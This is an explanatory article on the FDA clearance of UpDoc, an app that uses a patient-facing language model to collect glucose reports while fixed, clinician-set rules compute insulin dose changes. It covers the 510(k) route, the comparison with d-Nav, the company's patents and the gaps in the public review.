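# UpDoc's FDA clearance for an AI agent that guides insulin dosing

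## What UpDoc announced, and the background needed to follow it

UpDoc is a prescription app that gives adults with type 2 diabetes instructions on how much insulin to take. A clinician sets the treatment plan, the patient reports glucose readings and symptoms by speaking, typing or tapping, and the software computes the next dose from the plan. Its maker, a start-up from Palo Alto, California, is also called UpDoc.

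UpDoc (2026) announced on 25 June that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared its software for marketing. The company called the product the "first Software as a Medical Device (SaMD) that uses patient-facing large language models" and itself the "first FDA-cleared agentic clinical AI platform" meant to assist doctors, not replace them. Software as a medical device is the regulatory term for software that performs a medical function without being part of a physical instrument. "Patient-facing" means that the patient converses with the language model directly, whereas many hospital systems use such models only to draft notes for doctors. "Clinical AI" is the company's own category: AI that delivers care that once required a licensed clinician. In Oxeon's *Are Doctors Getting Replaced?*, UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, gives the shorthand that clinical AI does what a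 resident (a doctor in training) can do by signing an order and a medical student cannot.

The release gave the example of a patient whose glucose has been drifting out of range. The platform detects the trend, starts adjusting the insulin within physician-approved limits, triggers a follow-up test and records everything in the patient's electronic health record, all without an appointment.

UpDoc said it had raised $18 million to date in seed funding, a start-up's early money from outside investors. The backers are the venture firms Cathay Innovation, Pear VC, Polaris Partners and Section 32, the drug maker Eli Lilly, the Mayo Clinic, the American Diabetes Association, and Oxeon, which recruits executives for health companies and invests in some of them. Several have other stakes in diabetes care. Lilly sells insulin, and the American Diabetes Association publishes treatment standards that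 US clinicians widely follow. Four of the backers had invested by January 2024, so the $18 million is probably the total from more than one round.

The company also reported initial deployments at four health systems and named three of them: Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health. The fourth is very likely Stanford Health Care, since Vakili listed Stanford among the deployment sites in an interview for Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*. Some of the deployment work was not yet done. In the release, Allegheny's head of primary care spoke of the "future integration" of UpDoc with the network's health records.

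### From a Stanford trial to the announcement

Vakili and his co-founder Ashwin Nayak, the chief technology officer, are physicians on the Stanford faculty who met during their training there. Vakili practises primary care and spent seven years at Polaris Partners before running UpDoc. Nayak treats hospital inpatients and has a background in machine learning and app development, according to Stanford Medicine's *Ashwin Nayak*. Oxeon dates their idea to 2020, when a growing number of companies were collecting readings from patients at home. Billing rules gave those companies a financial incentive to gather 16 days of data, but Vakili complained that the data seldom changed anyone's treatment. The founders instead want software to act on the readings under a physician's direction, an approach they call remote patient intervention.

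They first tested it in a randomized trial at Stanford, with a voice assistant that managed basal insulin, the long-acting kind usually taken once a day. The trial ran from 24 March 2021 to 1 December 2022, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions for software makers. The results appeared in JAMA Network Open in December 2023. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that the trial used a research system that "wasn't UpDoc at that time". Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) places the company's founding three months after the trial ended, which would be early 2023.

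UpDoc launched publicly on 4 January 2024. Polaris Partners had led its first funding round, with Oxeon, Eli Lilly and the Mayo Clinic taking part, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). The founders pointed to their 32-patient trial, in which 81% of patients with the voice assistant had their glucose under control after eight weeks, compared with 25% of those in usual care. Vakili already called the AI "clinician directed", meaning that it follows a plan set in advance by doctors and pharmacists, and humans step back in when a patient enters "any gray area". Fox, in *UpDoc to develop conversational, assistant-directed AI providers*, reported at the time that the technology ran on several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, through Microsoft's cloud, and Google's MedLM.

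The FDA's review took less than three months. Its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency received UpDoc's submission on 29 September 2025 and cleared it on 23 December 2025, under the number K253281. Innolitics found that a public device register has listed "UpDoc V1.0" since 13 January 2026, with a status that allows commercial distribution.

UpDoc did little to publicize the clearance for the next five months. When the American Diabetes Association (2026) announced its investment in UpDoc on 2 June, its press release ended with a short description of the company that did not mention the FDA. On 25 June, six months and two days after the clearance, UpDoc used nearly the same description but added "FDA-cleared" before "provider-integrated platform".

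### Which clearance the announcement refers to

UpDoc's release gave no date or number for the clearance. It described a platform that adjusts medications, arranges laboratory tests and coordinates care teams, while the FDA's December file (K253281) covers only insulin instructions for adults with type 2 diabetes. Innolitics therefore left open, on the day of the announcement, whether UpDoc meant K253281 or a newer clearance with added agent functions. Makers often publicise a clearance days or weeks before it appears in the FDA's public database, so a newer one could have existed but not yet been listed.

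Later accounts suggest that the clearance UpDoc announced is K253281. HLTH's article of 2 July, *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026), gives that number. Two law firms' articles agree. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* connects the announcement with the letter of 23 December, and Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* says the FDA had "quietly cleared" the product in December. All three may have relied on the same public database as Innolitics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Oxeon's account is stronger evidence because Oxeon is an investor in the company and based its account on a conversation with Vakili. It says the device announced in June supports insulin management for adults with type 2 diabetes, which is what K253281 covers.

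UpDoc's June announcement refers to K253281, and the databases make a second clearance by then unlikely. *Updoc, Inc*, a listing of the company's FDA submissions, showed exactly one on 26 May 2026. In mid-June, the newest entries in Innolitics' *NDC · Calculator, Drug Dose*, a list of devices in UpDoc's product category, belonged to other companies, including Glytec and Glooko. The FDA would have had to grant a second clearance in the roughly four weeks before the announcement, and later reports mention none. *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026), a September report on a federal research award to UpDoc, describes the company's earlier clearance simply as one for an insulin management system.

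### Why insulin doses need frequent adjustment

More than 40 million Americans live with diabetes, by the American Diabetes Association's count, and diagnosed diabetes accounts for a quarter of US healthcare spending. Most have type 2, in which the body's cells respond weakly to insulin, the hormone that lets them take up glucose from the blood. Over the years the pancreas also makes less insulin. Glucose then builds up in the blood and slowly damages the eyes, kidneys, nerves and blood vessels. Many patients manage with other drugs, but some need to inject insulin. They commonly start with basal insulin, which controls glucose between meals and overnight.

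Clinicians use two measurements to guide insulin treatment. Fasting glucose is the blood glucose level before the first meal of the day, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Patients can measure it at home, and it is the main guide to the basal dose. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months and shows whether the treatment as a whole is working.

No test shows the right dose in advance. Vakili starts patients on a dose based on body weight, but two people of the same weight can need very different amounts. Starting high is dangerous because too much insulin causes hypoglycemia, or very low blood glucose. The person becomes shaky or confused and, in severe cases, loses consciousness or dies. The clinician therefore starts with a low dose and raises it step by step, checking fasting readings after each change, until the readings reach the target range. This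 process, called insulin titration, can start again whenever the patient gains or loses weight, falls ill or changes medication.

How quickly a patient reaches the right dose depends heavily on how often the dose is adjusted. Suppose a patient starts on 10 units a day, turns out to need 40, and goes up by 2 units at a time. Those 15 increases take about six weeks if they happen every three days, but almost four years if they happen only at quarterly appointments. Clinicians would make larger increases at quarterly visits, but these bring a greater risk of hypoglycemia, and the patient then lives with each dose for months before anyone reviews it.

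In ordinary care, doctors adjust insulin doses at routine diabetes visits, which usually come every three to six months. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that a patient goes home with a starting dose and instructions to write down their blood sugar readings, brings the readings back about three months later, gets one adjustment and goes home again. Vakili said studies show that it can take more than a year to control blood sugar this way.

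Doctors also hold back during visits. Researchers use the term therapeutic inertia for when a clinician sees that glucose is too high but does not intensify treatment. According to Simplify, a job board that profiles the company, the founders' 2023 trial paper attributed inadequate insulin doses to inertia, physicians' lack of time and other problems to address in a short appointment. The founders are selling a product to address therapeutic inertia, but diabetes researchers had studied it for many years before UpDoc existed.

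### Clearance, approval and the FDA's device classes

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple items such as bandages, and Class III covers devices that sustain life or carry the greatest risk, such as pacemakers. UpDoc is in Class II, between the two, under the product code for drug dose calculators. Makers of devices in every class must meet general controls, which include registering with the FDA, following good manufacturing practice and labelling the product truthfully. Class II devices can face additional requirements.

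Class II devices usually reach the market through the 510(k), named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker chooses a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and argues that its own product is substantially equivalent. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kind of safety question and the maker's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate may itself have come to market by comparison with an earlier device, and this chain can go back to products sold before 28 May 1976, when Congress gave the FDA its modern powers over devices.

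UpDoc's predicate is Hygieia's d-Nav System. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, both products have the same intended use, which is to manage medication for adults with type 2 diabetes by giving insulin instructions that follow a healthcare provider's plan. Both need a prescription. In its own summary for the agency, which Innolitics reproduces with the clearance letter, UpDoc said the key differences were its voice and chat interfaces and its handling of symptoms.

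Since a 510(k) is based on a comparison, the maker often doesn't need a clinical trial and can rely on engineering and performance data. The database entry *K253281* lists the review time as 85 days and describes it as notably fast, although the average for the same review panel is 88 days.

If a new kind of device has no suitable predicate and its risk is low to moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route, which FDA's *Medical Device Databases* describes as a way to classify novel devices. The FDA judges the device on its own evidence and creates a classification for it, and later products can use the device as their predicate. Most Class III devices must go through premarket approval, the most demanding route. The maker must provide scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that gives reasonable assurance the device is safe and effective.

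A 510(k) makes a device "FDA-cleared", meaning the agency found it equivalent to one already on sale. Only premarket approval makes a device "FDA-approved". In its letter to UpDoc, the FDA pointed to a regulation titled "Misbranding by reference to premarket notification", which bars companies from presenting a clearance as an official approval. In its December decision, the agency also authorized a predetermined change control plan, a list of future changes that UpDoc may make without a new submission if it follows the plan.

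### Language models and agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. This training lets it hold a conversation and turn casual speech into structured data. If a patient says, "I was about one-forty this morning, and I forgot last night's shot," an LLM can convert this into a glucose value of 140 mg/dL and a missed dose for another program to use. However, an LLM's output can vary even when the input stays the same. Software with fixed rules is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same result. It is therefore important to know which parts of an insulin-dosing product use a language model and which follow fixed rules.

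An agent is AI software that takes steps toward a goal, such as asking questions, recording the answers, acting on them and following up, whereas a plain chatbot only replies. Vakili compared UpDoc's agents to the coding agents that engineers now trust with whole tasks. Innolitics distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of the word. In the broad sense, a medical agent would take an open-ended clinical goal, reason its way to a diagnosis, choose its own tools, decide on a treatment and revise the plan over time. In the narrow sense, the agent keeps checking in with the patient, gathers information, carries out steps that a clinician has authorized and calls for help when a case falls outside them. The FDA's decision summary uses the word only in a product name, "UpDoc Agent," which refers to the Conversation Service, the part of the software that talks with the patient. The software also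 has a separate Clinical Service.

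## How the software turns a conversation into an insulin instruction

The Conversation Service and the Clinical Service are parts of one cloud application, which clinicians use through a web portal and patients use through an iPhone or Android app. Most public information about these parts comes from two documents on the December clearance. UpDoc's technical summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, is the more detailed one. The FDA's own decision summary has less on the dosing rules but makes clear that they are deterministic.

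### What the clinician sets

The clinician opens the portal from the patient's electronic health record and sets up an insulin plan. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that he now prescribes a treatment plan for the next six to 12 months instead of the insulin itself.

The portal offers four types of plan. A basal plan uses only long-acting insulin. A bolus plan uses only fast-acting insulin, which patients take to cover the rise in glucose after a meal. A basal-bolus plan combines the two. The last type uses twice-daily injections of premixed insulin, which contains a slower and a faster component.

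The clinician also selects the drug. The FDA lists 14 insulins that the software supports: five long- or intermediate-acting, four mealtime and five premixed. The range is much wider than in the founders' Stanford trial, which covered only basal insulin. The software is not for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin.

The clinician then enters a starting dose, a maximum dose and a rule for how much to change the dose when glucose is outside the target range. The plan also needs safety protocols for low glucose, high glucose and related non-emergency symptoms. Depending on the protocol, the app may tell the patient to eat something sweet, contact the clinician or seek immediate medical attention.

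The documents are less clear about how much control the clinician has over the glucose target. UpDoc's summary lists targets among the settings the clinician configures, but elsewhere describes a fixed range that depends on the chosen plan. The FDA's decision summary mentions a "default goal fasting blood glucose range". Each plan probably comes with a default range that the clinician can accept or change.

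### What the patient reports

Patients can speak to the UpDoc Agent, type to it in a chat or enter data on a keypad. They report four kinds of information:

- glucose readings, each marked as fasting, before a meal or after a meal
- the insulin doses they actually took
- the type and timing of their meals
- any symptoms

The meaning of a glucose reading depends on when it was taken and whether the patient has been taking the prescribed doses. A level of 170 mg/dL before breakfast suggests that the basal dose is too low, while the same level an hour after lunch may need no response. If a patient skipped last night's injection, a high reading this morning doesn't show that the prescribed dose is too small, and raising the dose could cause hypoglycemia once the patient resumes injections.

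UpDoc includes missed doses in its dose calculation but has not published the rule for handling them. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports that UpDoc's research predecessor, a voice assistant, changed a dose only when the patient met strict criteria for both glucose data and insulin use.

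The app can also receive glucose readings directly from a Bluetooth meter or a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn on the body that measures glucose throughout the day. These readings arrive as numbers, so no language model has to extract them from speech. The patient still has to report meals and symptoms, and a glucose meter doesn't record whether someone took their insulin.

The cleared version seems to make limited use of meal information. The software records what kind of meal the patient had and when, but the FDA lists carbohydrate counting among the features UpDoc may add later under its change control plan.

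The FDA documents describe conversations inside the phone app. In his August 2026 interview, Vakili said that the AI also calls and messages patients. The change control plan allows new ways of collecting the same data, so UpDoc may have added phone calls after the clearance. Vakili may instead have been describing the company's wider platform.

### How the software computes the next dose

UpDoc's summary gives the main dosing rules but not the full formula.

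| Rule | What the cleared software does |
|---|---|
| Glucose target | Uses a fixed range for each plan, for example 80 to 130 mg/dL |
| Size of a change | Depends on the distance from the target and the "intensity" of the plan |
| Limit on a single change | Follows the clinician's protocol, with a default safeguard of ±20% |
| Increases | Allows one every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin and the clinician's choice |
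| Decreases | Allows one every day, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician |
| Highest dose | Stays within the maximum that the clinician entered |

The software raises doses more slowly than it lowers them. Too much insulin can cause hypoglycemia within hours, so a patient with low glucose may need a smaller dose that same day. High glucose does its damage slowly, so a few more days on a dose that is too small matter much less. Long-acting insulin also takes several days to show its full effect at a new dose. If the software raised the dose every morning, it would be reacting to readings that did not yet reflect the previous increase.

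The review after repeated decreases also matters because a patient who needs less insulin day after day may be ill, eating too little or losing kidney function, which slows the removal of insulin from the body. A smaller dose treats the low glucose but not its cause. UpDoc has not published how many decreases trigger the review.

The 20% limit applies to each change, not to the total increase. Four 20% increases, one every three days, would double a dose in 12 days (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), so the maximum dose is an important safeguard. Clinicians can also change the 20% default, whereas the limit in the predicate, d-Nav, is fixed.

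The patient follows the new instruction until the next adjustment is due. The clinician approves the rules in advance, but the FDA documents describe no step in which a clinician approves each dose before the patient receives it. The clinician can later use the portal to check the patient's glucose, meals, symptoms and doses, and every instruction the software gave. Vakili said physicians at the health systems still double-check the system, but he did not say whether they do this before or after a dose changes.

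### Symptoms and the system lock

A reported symptom can prevent a dose increase that the glucose readings would otherwise lead to. The software records whether a symptom is present and then follows the clinician's plan. UpDoc told the FDA that the software does not interpret or diagnose symptoms.

If the plan includes a symptom the patient reports, the software may change the dose or lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention. If the plan does not include the symptom, the software always locks and gives that advice. UpDoc said this prevents the software from increasing insulin when a patient has reported a new symptom.

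Suppose a plan lists shakiness as a sign of low glucose. A patient who reports it might get an instruction to eat something sweet, followed by a smaller dose. If the patient instead reports chest pain, which the plan doesn't list, the software locks and tells the patient to get medical help.

This cautious rule could interrupt treatment for minor complaints. Taken literally, it would lock the software for a patient who mentions a sore throat. UpDoc has not published how a lock ends or what dose the patient should take in the meantime. A patient who stopped taking insulin altogether during a lock could develop dangerously high glucose.

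The software does not diagnose symptoms, but the rule also depends on matching the patient's words to the symptoms in the plan. With an on-screen list, the patient would tap the right one. In a conversation, the patient might say "I felt a bit wobbly", and the Conversation Service would have to determine whether this counts as shakiness. A match could lower the dose, while a new, unlisted symptom would lock the system. If the service missed the remark, the dose could go up.

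### A worked example

The following example is an illustration. Its adjustment rule and patient data are invented, and the order of the checks may differ from UpDoc's.

A patient takes 20 units of basal insulin every evening. The clinician has set a fasting glucose target of 80 to 130 mg/dL and a maximum dose of 50 units. If the average of three fasting readings is above the target, the dose goes up by 2 units, at most once every three days. The default limit of 20% applies.

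On three mornings the patient reports 162, 171 and 168 mg/dL. The patient also reports taking every injection and having no symptoms. The software would then go through these steps:

1. It finds no symptoms, low readings or missed doses that would prevent an increase.
2. It confirms that three days have passed since the last change.
3. It calculates the average: (162 + 171 + 168) ÷ 3 = 167 mg/dL.
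4. It compares 167 with the top of the target range, 130, and finds that the average is too high.
5. It applies the clinician's rule: 20 + 2 = 22 units.
6. It checks the change against the limit. An increase of 2 units is 10% of 20, which is below 20%, and 22 units is below the maximum of 50.

The patient receives the instruction to take 22 units each evening. After at least three more days, the software can repeat the calculation with new readings.

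Suppose the third reading was 64 mg/dL, which is too low. The average of 162, 171 and 64 is 132, still just above the target, so a rule that used only the average would raise the dose of a patient who had just had hypoglycemia. The software therefore needs a separate rule for low readings. UpDoc's summary is consistent with such a rule, since it describes daily decreases and instructions for patients who report low glucose, but it doesn't give the reading at which the dose goes down.

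A 2-unit increase stays within the default limit only if the patient takes at least 10 units. For a patient starting on 8 units, it would be a 25% increase, which exceeds the limit. The software could instead raise the dose by 1 unit, make no change or ask the clinician, but UpDoc has not published which it does.

### Where the language model sits

UpDoc (2026) said in its June announcement that the device uses patient-facing large language models. Neither FDA document mentions a language model, but they refer to voice and chat interfaces, a Conversation Service and the UpDoc Agent. The model's place in the system is therefore an inference from the company's statement and the FDA's description of the software.

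Strong evidence indicates that the language model does not choose the dose. UpDoc told the FDA that the software determines its instructions "based solely on a treatment protocol defined by the prescribing healthcare provider". According to the decision summary, any change under the change control plan must also "maintain deterministic insulin dosing logic", so the cleared version must already have such logic.

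The documents are less exact about which component does the calculation. They place it in the cloud application, which contains both services, but do not explicitly assign it to the Clinical Service. Judging by the services' names, the Clinical Service probably does it, and two outside analyses support this reading. Steptoe describes a locked-down dosing algorithm with a language model that handles the conversation. Innolitics similarly describes a design with conversation on the outside, structured data in the middle and the clinician's protocol at the core. Both were interpreting public material, and neither reported inspecting the software.

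The founders had already separated conversation from dosing in their research system. Nayak and colleagues built it on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and described it as "rules based and deterministic". A clinician used a web portal to choose the starting dose, the target range and the instructions for adjusting the dose. The patient then spoke to a smart speaker for about two minutes a day and received an updated instruction. The dosing rules came from two US associations of endocrinologists (hormone specialists). The researchers wrote that they had not designed the system to let AI decide the dose independently. UpDoc's cleared product is a later system that keeps much of this structure.

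Patients report their data through the Conversation Service and can also receive their new instructions through it, so errors could occur at either step. In the worked example, if the service recorded 168 as 68, a fixed rule would calculate correctly from the wrong number and might lower a dose that should have gone up. The service could also misstate the "22 units" instruction, even after a correct calculation.

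UpDoc could prevent errors of the second kind by inserting the computed number into a fixed sentence that the language model cannot rewrite. The public documents do not show whether it does this. The app keeps a record of the current insulin instructions, so a patient who is unsure what the agent said can look them up.

### What the patents add

UpDoc's patents give more detail on how a conversation can supply data to a dosing rule. Justia's *Patents Assigned to UpDoc Inc* lists two granted US patents, both naming Vakili and Nayak as inventors. The first, number 12251242, covers a voice-based method for prescribing and managing medication for type 2 diabetes. It dates from an October 2023 application and was granted in March 2025.

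According to Innolitics, this patent describes setting up a large language model with agenda prompts, intents and slot values. A prompt is the text that instructs a model, and an agenda prompt presumably sets out the topics for a conversation. An intent is what the speaker wants to do, such as report a glucose reading. A slot value is a detail the software needs to complete that task, such as the number or the time of the reading.

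For example, if a patient says "It was one sixty-eight when I got up", the intent is to report glucose, and the slot values are 168 mg/dL and fasting. If the patient adds "I took my insulin" without giving the dose, the dose slot stays empty and the agent can ask for the amount. The model never has to suggest the patient's next insulin dose.

In the patent's examples, a separate clinical algorithm receives the glucose and medication records. It compares them with thresholds, checks for missed doses and episodes of hypoglycemia, and works out any change. The conversational agent then tells the patient the result.

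The second patent, number 12470655, covers telephone calls. UpDoc applied for it in September 2024 and received it in November 2025. The system calls a person, collects spoken answers and converts them into formatted data for an "application engine", a program with a protocol that users can configure. The data can trigger the next step of the protocol or update what someone sees on a screen. The program that handles speech is again separate from the one that applies the rules.

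Innolitics also found two published patent applications from 2025, WO2025090951A1 and US20250331781A1. They extend the approach to medication management more broadly and add rules engines and frameworks for diagnosis.

The patents are weaker evidence than the FDA documents because companies often seek protection for more than they have built. For instance, the first patent includes starting a diabetes medication automatically, while in the cleared product the clinician chooses the insulin and its starting dose. Innolitics cautions that the patents don't prove how the cleared software works. But they do show that, before the FDA submission, the founders had described a design in which a language model collects the facts and a separate algorithm determines the dose.

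Innolitics inferred a likely sequence from the FDA documents and the patents. Speech recognition turns the patient's voice into text, and a language model extracts the facts from it. The software asks the patient to confirm those facts and checks that they are complete and in the right format. The Clinical Service then applies the clinician's plan, and the agent or the app gives the patient the result.

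Repeating a reading back to the patient ("You said 168, is that right?") before using it would catch many mistakes, though it is unclear whether UpDoc's agent does this. Neither FDA document describes such a step, but UpDoc may still have included one, since public summaries omit much of what a company submits.

### Which models UpDoc has used

The only public report that names specific models is Fox's, from UpDoc's launch in January 2024. It listed GPT-4, MedLM (Google's group of models for healthcare) and "Vertex AI models". Vertex AI is a Google cloud service that offers many models, so that entry does not identify a particular one.

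The report also didn't explain what each model did. One could have spoken with patients while another prepared summaries for clinicians. UpDoc submitted its product to the FDA 20 months later and could have replaced all of the models by then.

In August 2026, Healthcare Innovation asked Vakili how the rise of large language models had affected the platform. He said that "frontier models", the most capable ones available, keep improving and make conversations with patients more seamless, but he did not name any.

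In September, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, had selected it to lead the development of an autonomous clinical AI system, with Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA taking part. This is a separate project, for an agent that treats heart failure, as Pennic (2026) reported in *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M*. OpenAI's role in it does not show which model the cleared insulin product uses.

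The model's version and prompts are not public either. Innolitics found no public information on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary, or on the tests UpDoc used to validate it. The consultancy also asked whether fixed code stands between the model and every clinical action, or whether the model can start some actions itself. The FDA's requirement of deterministic logic largely answers this question for insulin doses, but it remains open for other actions, such as sending a reminder or alerting a clinician.

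Two language models, or two versions of the same model, can extract different facts from the same sentence. Changing the prompt can also change what a model extracts. Outside researchers can test language models on conversations about insulin, but they can't reproduce UpDoc's Conversation Service without knowing its model and instructions.

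## What the FDA examined, and what it did not

FDA reviewers could ask UpDoc about its model, prompts and tests, but the full submission is confidential, so the public can judge the review only from the two summaries of the December clearance. UpDoc made its case for equivalence in the 510(k) summary, dated four days before the decision. The six-page decision summary by the FDA's reviewers is better evidence of what the agency accepted. Neither document includes numerical test results.

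### How UpDoc compares with d-Nav

UpDoc and its predicate, d-Nav, share an intended use and the FDA's product code for drug dose calculators. Like UpDoc, d-Nav changes doses without the prescriber approving each change, according to Hygieia's 2019 summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *d-Nav System*. UpDoc therefore did not have to justify automatic dose changes as a new feature.

The company's comparison for the FDA shows these main differences:

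| Feature | UpDoc | d-Nav |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry | Keypad, chat or voice | Keypad |
| Symptoms | Can change the dose or lock the software | Not among the inputs |
| Supported insulins | 14 | 11 |
| Carbohydrate counting | Not in the cleared version | Available in one plan |
| Limit on one change | Clinician's protocol, with a ±20% default | ±20%, or up to 30% for increases in basal-bolus plans |
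| Increases | Every 3 to 10 days | At most weekly |
| Decreases | Daily, with clinician review if repeated | Daily |

UpDoc is more cautious in some ways. d-Nav does not ask about symptoms, so it cannot hold back a dose increase because a patient feels unwell. But d-Nav stops adjusting if the patient's actual doses differ too much from the recommended ones, and UpDoc's summary does not mention an equivalent check.

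UpDoc can also raise doses faster than d-Nav. In four weeks, d-Nav can increase a dose four times and UpDoc nine times. If every increase were 20%, d-Nav would roughly double the dose and UpDoc would multiply it by about five (1.2⁹ ≈ 5.2), unless the dose reached the clinician's maximum first. Few patients would come near this, because increases stop once glucose is in range. Clinicians also often raise basal insulin every few days. But if the software kept recording readings higher than the patient's actual glucose, UpDoc could do more harm than d-Nav before anyone noticed.

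The public documents contain little about the faster schedule. UpDoc included it in a table but not in its written list of key differences. The comparison table in the FDA's decision summary lists only one difference, the range of insulins. The reviewers may have examined the other differences, but they did not publish their reasons for accepting them.

### Why a lung-function regulation applies

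The FDA cleared UpDoc under a regulation titled "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator". These calculators estimate how well a healthy person's lungs should work, typically from age, height and sex, so that a doctor can compare a patient's results with the expected values. Innolitics' *21 CFR 868.1890* quotes the regulation's one-sentence definition, which covers devices that calculate normal lung values "based on empirical equations". Like these calculators, an insulin app applies a formula to a patient's data.

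The FDA separates the calculators under this regulation by product code, which its *Medical Device Classification Product Codes* describes as a method of classifying and tracking devices internally. Drug dose calculators have the code NDC, and lung-function calculators have another. According to its *Product Classification*, the FDA assigns NDC devices to clinical chemistry reviewers, although the regulation belongs to anesthesiology.

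Drug dose calculators have been in this group since at least 2001. In August of that year, the FDA (2001) cleared the Intelligent Dosing System under the same regulation and code. Its letter explained that a finding of equivalence "results in a classification for your device". A new calculator therefore joins the class of its predicate, and UpDoc's predicates form a chain back to that product:

- **2001:** Clinicians used the Intelligent Dosing System to calculate the next dose of any drug. Its maker warned them not to base a medical decision on the software alone.
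- **2008:** My Insulin Doser gave the same algorithm to patients, for insulin only.
- **2019:** d-Nav put insulin adjustment on smartphones and changed doses without the prescriber's agreement each time.
- **2025:** UpDoc added conversation and symptom reports.

The Intelligent Dosing System had a predicate too, a dose calculator made by RetinaLabs. Each step in the chain was fairly small, but together they lead from a tool whose results a doctor had to check to an app that talks with patients at home and changes their insulin.

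The regulation contains nothing specific to AI. Innolitics noted that it has no detailed list of special controls, the device-specific requirements that the FDA often writes when it creates a new class through the De Novo route. For example, the regulation did not require UpDoc to report how accurately its agent records spoken glucose readings.

### What UpDoc submitted

UpDoc gave the FDA results from three kinds of testing: software, cybersecurity and human factors.

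The FDA considered the software a "major" level of concern because its dosing instructions could affect patient safety. In the agency's 2005 guidance, this is the highest of three levels and applies when a software failure could lead to death or serious injury. The level determines how much documentation the maker must provide and does not mean the software is unsafe. d-Nav and My Insulin Doser had the same level.

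UpDoc's documentation had to link each software requirement to the design and to tests. For example, if one requirement were that the software never exceed the clinician's maximum dose, the company would show which part of the program enforces this and test it with doses just below, at and above the maximum. UpDoc also had to identify what could go wrong and explain how it had reduced each risk. The reviewers found the documentation sufficient and wrote that the testing covered "anticipated use scenarios," but they did not list the scenarios.

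An attacker who changed a glucose reading or a treatment plan could change a patient's dose. UpDoc told the FDA that it had followed the agency's cybersecurity guidance, but neither document describes the attacks UpDoc tested or any weaknesses it found.

In human factors studies, people from the intended user groups try a product while observers record their mistakes. UpDoc's participants were clinicians who treat diabetes and adults with type 2 diabetes who had varying experience with technology and with managing the disease. The FDA concluded that the participants could perform all critical tasks without errors that might compromise safety or treatment.

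The documents do not give the number of participants, the tasks or the error rates. FDA guidance generally recommends at least 15 people from each user group. A study of that size can reveal a confusing screen, but it easily misses rarer problems. If 1 in 20 patients would make a particular mistake, there is a 46% chance that nobody in a group of 15 would make it (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46).

UpDoc's summary states that "No clinical testing was performed", and the decision summary marks clinical studies as "Not applicable". The submission therefore did not rely on any study of whether patients using the cleared product reach their glucose targets or have less hypoglycemia. Neither document mentions the founders' Stanford trial, which tested an earlier system.

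Hygieia's summary for d-Nav presented no clinical data either, although a randomized trial of d-Nav exists. The summary for My Insulin Doser, which Innolitics reproduces, describes two studies but gives no results for either. One tested whether 55 people aged 18 to 80 could understand the instructions, and in the other, nursing home residents switched from diabetes pills to insulin.

### The language model is missing from the public file

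Neither document mentions a large language model. McGuireWoods presented the clearance as a path for products with patient-facing language models, but its evidence from the FDA file was a passage in UpDoc's summary on "conversational data collection".

The most likely explanation is that UpDoc described the language model in its confidential submission and both public summaries treated it as a way to enter data. The company had reportedly used language models since 2024, and at this level of concern it had to document the software's design in detail. UpDoc may instead have added the language model after the FDA reviewed a version with an older kind of speech software, but this is less likely because the company said in its June announcement that its cleared software uses language models.

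Even if the FDA knew about the model, the public file does not show how closely the reviewers examined it. They may have required tests with different accents, background noise and vague descriptions of symptoms, or they may have relied mainly on UpDoc's general software testing. The clearance is therefore weak evidence about how accurately the model understands patients.

The crucial point in the equivalence test was whether conversation raises a new kind of safety question. According to a decision form in the FDA's 2001 file on the Intelligent Dosing System, a device that raised such a question was not considered equivalent at the time. Otherwise, reviewers looked for accepted test methods and for data that showed equivalence.

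UpDoc could argue that a conversation carries the same risk as a keypad, since patients can also give the software the wrong number by mistyping. The counterargument is that a keypad records exactly what the patient enters, while a language model can misinterpret a patient who spoke correctly, miss a symptom, or interpret the same sentence differently on another day.

The FDA accepted that UpDoc was equivalent. Innolitics thinks the agency did not require a De Novo application because UpDoc's use is narrow and its dosing rules are fixed. It thinks the main remaining risk is that the model could extract the wrong facts or send them to the wrong place. This is a reasonable reading, but the decision summary does not discuss the question.

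### Changes UpDoc may make without a new submission

The FDA's decision summary lists five categories of change in UpDoc's predetermined change control plan (PCCP):

- **Defaults and definitions:** the default fasting glucose range, the number of readings in an average, the highest dose a clinician can enter, and which symptoms the system recognizes
- **Insulin products:** new insulins, near-copies of existing ones (biosimilars) and updated dose ranges
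- **Dosing features:** carbohydrate counting, corrections before meals, and sliding scales, which match a dose to the current glucose level
- **Interface:** more languages, such as Spanish or Mandarin, and changes to layout or appearance
- **Data entry:** new ways to collect the same information, such as Apple HealthKit or another glucose sensor

The decision summary describes this list as "six categories", but UpDoc's summary says five. The "six" is probably a drafting error or left over from an earlier version of the plan. There is no reason to assume that a missing sixth category covered the language model.

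Before UpDoc releases a change, it must test individual pieces of code, test how they work together and check that older functions still work. The software must pass every test. Glucose values from a new source must exactly match manually entered ones, and every unit conversion must be correct. For example, a reading of 10 in mmol/L, the unit used in many countries, must become 180 mg/dL.

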